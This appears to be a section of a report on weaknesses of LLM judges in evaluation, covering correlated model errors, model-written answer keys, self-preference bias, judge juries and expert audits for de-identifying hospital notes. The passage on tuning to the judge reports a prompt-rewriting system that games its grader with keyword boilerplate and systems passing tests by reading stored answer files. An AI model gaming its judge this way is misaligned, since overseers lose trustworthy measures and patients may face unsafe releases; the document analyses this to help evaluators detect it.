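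Using a judge from another company removes only some shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Coming from the same company raised agreement by about 2 points among the 71 models and 7 among the 349. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after accounting for company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

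These percentages don't measure how many identifying clues two models would both miss, because multiple-choice questions offer a few tempting wrong answers, while a case note can identify a patient in many ways. To measure that, a hospital could have two models rewrite the same notes, then ask people to mark the clues that remain. It would then count how many of these clues each model finds in its own rewrites and in the other's.

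### When a model writes the cases and the answers

A model can produce thousands of test cases with diagnoses attached, but its mistakes become part of the answer key. Suppose it writes 100 cases and gets 10 of the answers wrong. Two diagnostic systems, A and B, each solve 80 of the 90 cases with correct answers. On the other 10, A repeats eight of the key's mistakes, while B gives the correct diagnosis in eight. A scores 88 and B scores 80, although B diagnosed 88 cases correctly and A diagnosed 80.

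Kim and colleagues observed this kind of distortion when they used one model's answers as the key for questions whose true answers they knew. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the key looked better than they were, especially if they came from the same company. More accurate models looked worse than they were, because they received no credit for correct answers where the key was wrong. A test written by a model is therefore a poor way to find out whether a new system is better than that model.

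In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 scenarios for a coach they were developing for dental hygiene students. Claude wrote both the student's message and the feedback used as the reference answer, and no expert checked them. The researchers trained two small models on up to 3,800 scenarios, tested them on the other 200, and had five models judge the results.

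The Claude judge may have favoured models that had learned from Claude's writing. If it did, its scores should have become more generous relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,800 scenarios. None of the seven measures showed this pattern for both small models. This check is sensible, but 1,000 scenarios may have been enough for the models to pick up Claude's style.

The check also can't reveal errors in the reference answers. Every judge scored correctness and completeness by comparing the coach's feedback with Claude's. If Claude's feedback was wrong, both the Claude judge and the GPT judge would mark down a correct reply, and comparing their scores would show nothing unusual. DeShong and colleagues warn that judges can agree and still be inaccurate. They present their scores as a demonstration of the method, not as clinical evidence, and propose that experts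 grade the replies independently.

Expert review of the cases helps, but the experts have to check the answers as well as the stories. A reviewer who sees a plausible answer may accept it too readily, so the hospital should have clinicians diagnose a sample of the cases before they see the answer key.

### When developers tune a system to its judge

A team may use a model's scores to improve a system and then report the same model's scores as proof that it has improved. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running software that automatically rewrote a model's instructions and kept the changes that scored well. In one task, a judge compared the model's explanations with those of human contract reviewers. The judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, so the software made the model begin every explanation with a standard passage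 full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no better at finding defects.

A rewriting system could similarly learn to add "all identifying details have been generalised" to every note. If that sentence lowers the judge's risk rating, the notes will seem safer even if the ferry is still in them. This can happen with a judge from any model family. Wahi's figures come from one person's field report, and the compliance tests had fewer than 20 cases each, so the example is better evidence of how the effect works than of how large it usually is.

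The usual precaution is to hold back some cases and test the finished system on them. This reveals improvements that were only luck. If a hospital tries 20 prompts that each have a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on a different set of 100 notes, the best will score about 59% by chance. On new notes, it will score about 50%.

But testing on held-back cases doesn't detect tricks that work on the judge, because the same judge grades those cases. In Wahi's largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on 19 held-back cases. Wahi takes this as evidence that the improvement generalises, and it does suggest that the system had not simply adapted to particular cases. However, a model graded both sets, so some of the gain could still come from such tricks. The hospital should have experts grade some of the held-back cases.

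Wahi also recommends planting cases that no honest system can pass. The idea came from a faulty answer key that required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. Systems that passed had found the answers in stored files. They scored 47 out of 47 with access to those files and 68% without it.

### When the bias cancels

Suppose a judge adds 0.4 points to anything its own model family writes. If one model from that family wrote two versions that deserve 3.6 and 3.2, the judge gives them 4.0 and 3.6. Both scores are too high, but the difference between them is still correct. If a person wrote the better version instead, the judge gives both versions 3.6 and the difference disappears.

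The bias cancels only if it is the same for both versions. It might differ if one method lets the model write freely and the other restricts its wording.

In the psychiatric rewriting study, gpt-oss-120b wrote both kinds of rewrite and GPT-5 rated them. A uniform preference for text from OpenAI models therefore can't explain why GPT-5 rated the graph method as safer. It also can't explain why the gap between the methods was smaller in GPT-5's ratings than in the psychiatrists'. Such a preference would have shifted both averages in the same direction, but GPT-5's average was well below the psychiatrists' for the plain rewrites and slightly above theirs for the graph method's rewrites.

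A shared blind spot fits this pattern better. If GPT-5 misses some of the clues that gpt-oss-120b leaves in, it will miss more when a text contains more of them, which would shrink the gap between the two methods. The choice of cases could also explain the pattern, so the study doesn't establish a blind spot.

The diagnostic comparison is more exposed to same-family bias, because people wrote the originals and a model wrote the rewrites. If GPT-5 interprets its own family's text more easily, the rewrites will score too high, hiding some loss of information. The graph method's texts still scored lower than the originals, so with this bias the true loss would be even larger. The plain rewrites scored slightly higher than the originals, but the bias could be hiding a small loss. If GPT-5 had memorized the published cases, the results would be biased in the opposite direction. The answer key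 came from the published casebook, so it was independent of both models.

### A test with two writers and two judges

A hospital can look for family bias by having two models from different families rewrite the same notes and then having both judge all the rewrites. Suppose they score how well each rewrite preserves the clinical content, from 1 to 5, and experts score the same texts:

| | Text by model A | Text by model B | A's lead |
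|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Judge B | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Experts | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.2 |

Both judges score A's text higher, but its lead is 0.6 points with judge A and 0.1 with the other judge, a difference of 0.5. A judge's overall strictness doesn't affect this difference. If judge A gave every text half a point less, its scores would be 3.7 and 3.1, and the lead would still be 0.6.

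A judge's strictness is a problem in simpler comparisons. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that Terra was biased against itself.

Without the experts, the hospital can't tell how much of the 0.5 disagreement comes from each judge. It would all be judge A's error if A's true lead were 0.1, and all judge B's if the true lead were 0.6. The experts put the lead at 0.2, so judge A overstates it by 0.4 and judge B understates it by 0.1. Both judges favour their own model's text, but most of the disagreement comes from judge A.

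Averaging the two judges' scores still gives A too large a lead, 0.35, because their biases differ in size. A bias that both judges share also can't be detected from their scores alone. If the experts had scored B's text 0.1 points higher than A's, both judges would be wrong in favour of A's text, judge A by 0.7 and judge B by 0.2, but they would still disagree by 0.5.

The hospital also has to allow for chance. Suppose each judge's error about A's lead varies from note to note with a standard deviation of 1.2, and experts rate 50 notes in both versions. The 95% interval for the average error is then 0.07 to 0.73 for judge A and −0.43 to 0.23 for judge B. The hospital could conclude that judge A is biased but not that judge B is.

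Lim and Kim used one model to write and one to judge, so their study can't provide this comparison. To add it, they would need a second model family to both rewrite the histories and rate the results.

### Remedies and their limits

Using a judge from another family is the easiest remedy to adopt, and it should reduce the preference for familiar text. But the new judge may still have learned from the writer's output, which is hard to rule out because companies rarely disclose all their training data. It also shares many factual errors with the writer and may be less capable than the judge it replaces.

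*A mixed jury* can reduce one model family's preference for its own outputs. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among judges from five families, self-preference fell but did not disappear. Awuni and colleagues found that a jury with one judge from a competitor's family disagreed with a balanced jury in 18.5% of comparisons.

Juries are less useful against shared errors. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of ρ, then *k* judges are worth about

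*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that changing the model family or the style of the prompt didn't eliminate their shared errors. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

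*Planted leaks and errors* give the hospital known faults to look for. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) used models to damage correct texts to specified degrees, then tested whether automatic scoring methods detected the damage. It compared the resulting ranking of the scoring methods with a ranking based on human judgements. The two rankings correlated at up to 0.96 for answers to questions in Czech, but only at 0.28 to 0.49 for English-to-Czech translation. How well planted errors substitute for human ratings can therefore depend on the task.

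Eigler and colleagues consider circularity a critical problem when the model that plants the errors also judges. A model asked to hide clues in a note will tend to choose details that it treats as identifying, so it should find them easily. If it treats relatives as harmless, it won't plant a clue about the patient's twin sister. People who know the patients or the local area should therefore choose at least some of the clues.

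*Real cases with expert audits* are the strongest remedy, because neither the cases nor the verdicts come from a model. The experts also need to read texts on which the models agree. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all were wrong on 51. If they gave the same wrong answer as each other on each of those 51 items, 15% of their unanimous verdicts were errors. An audit limited to disagreements, like the one in Grötzner and Tippe's codebook study, would miss all of these errors.

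Suppose two models check 1,000 rewritten notes. They agree that 900 are safe and 60 are identifying, and they disagree about 40. If the experts read only the 40, they learn nothing about the 900 notes that the hospital is about to release. If they also read 100 of the 900 at random and find no identifying text, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the 900 are identifying. That still allows up to 26 identifying notes, so the hospital may want the experts to read more than 100 before it releases the 900.
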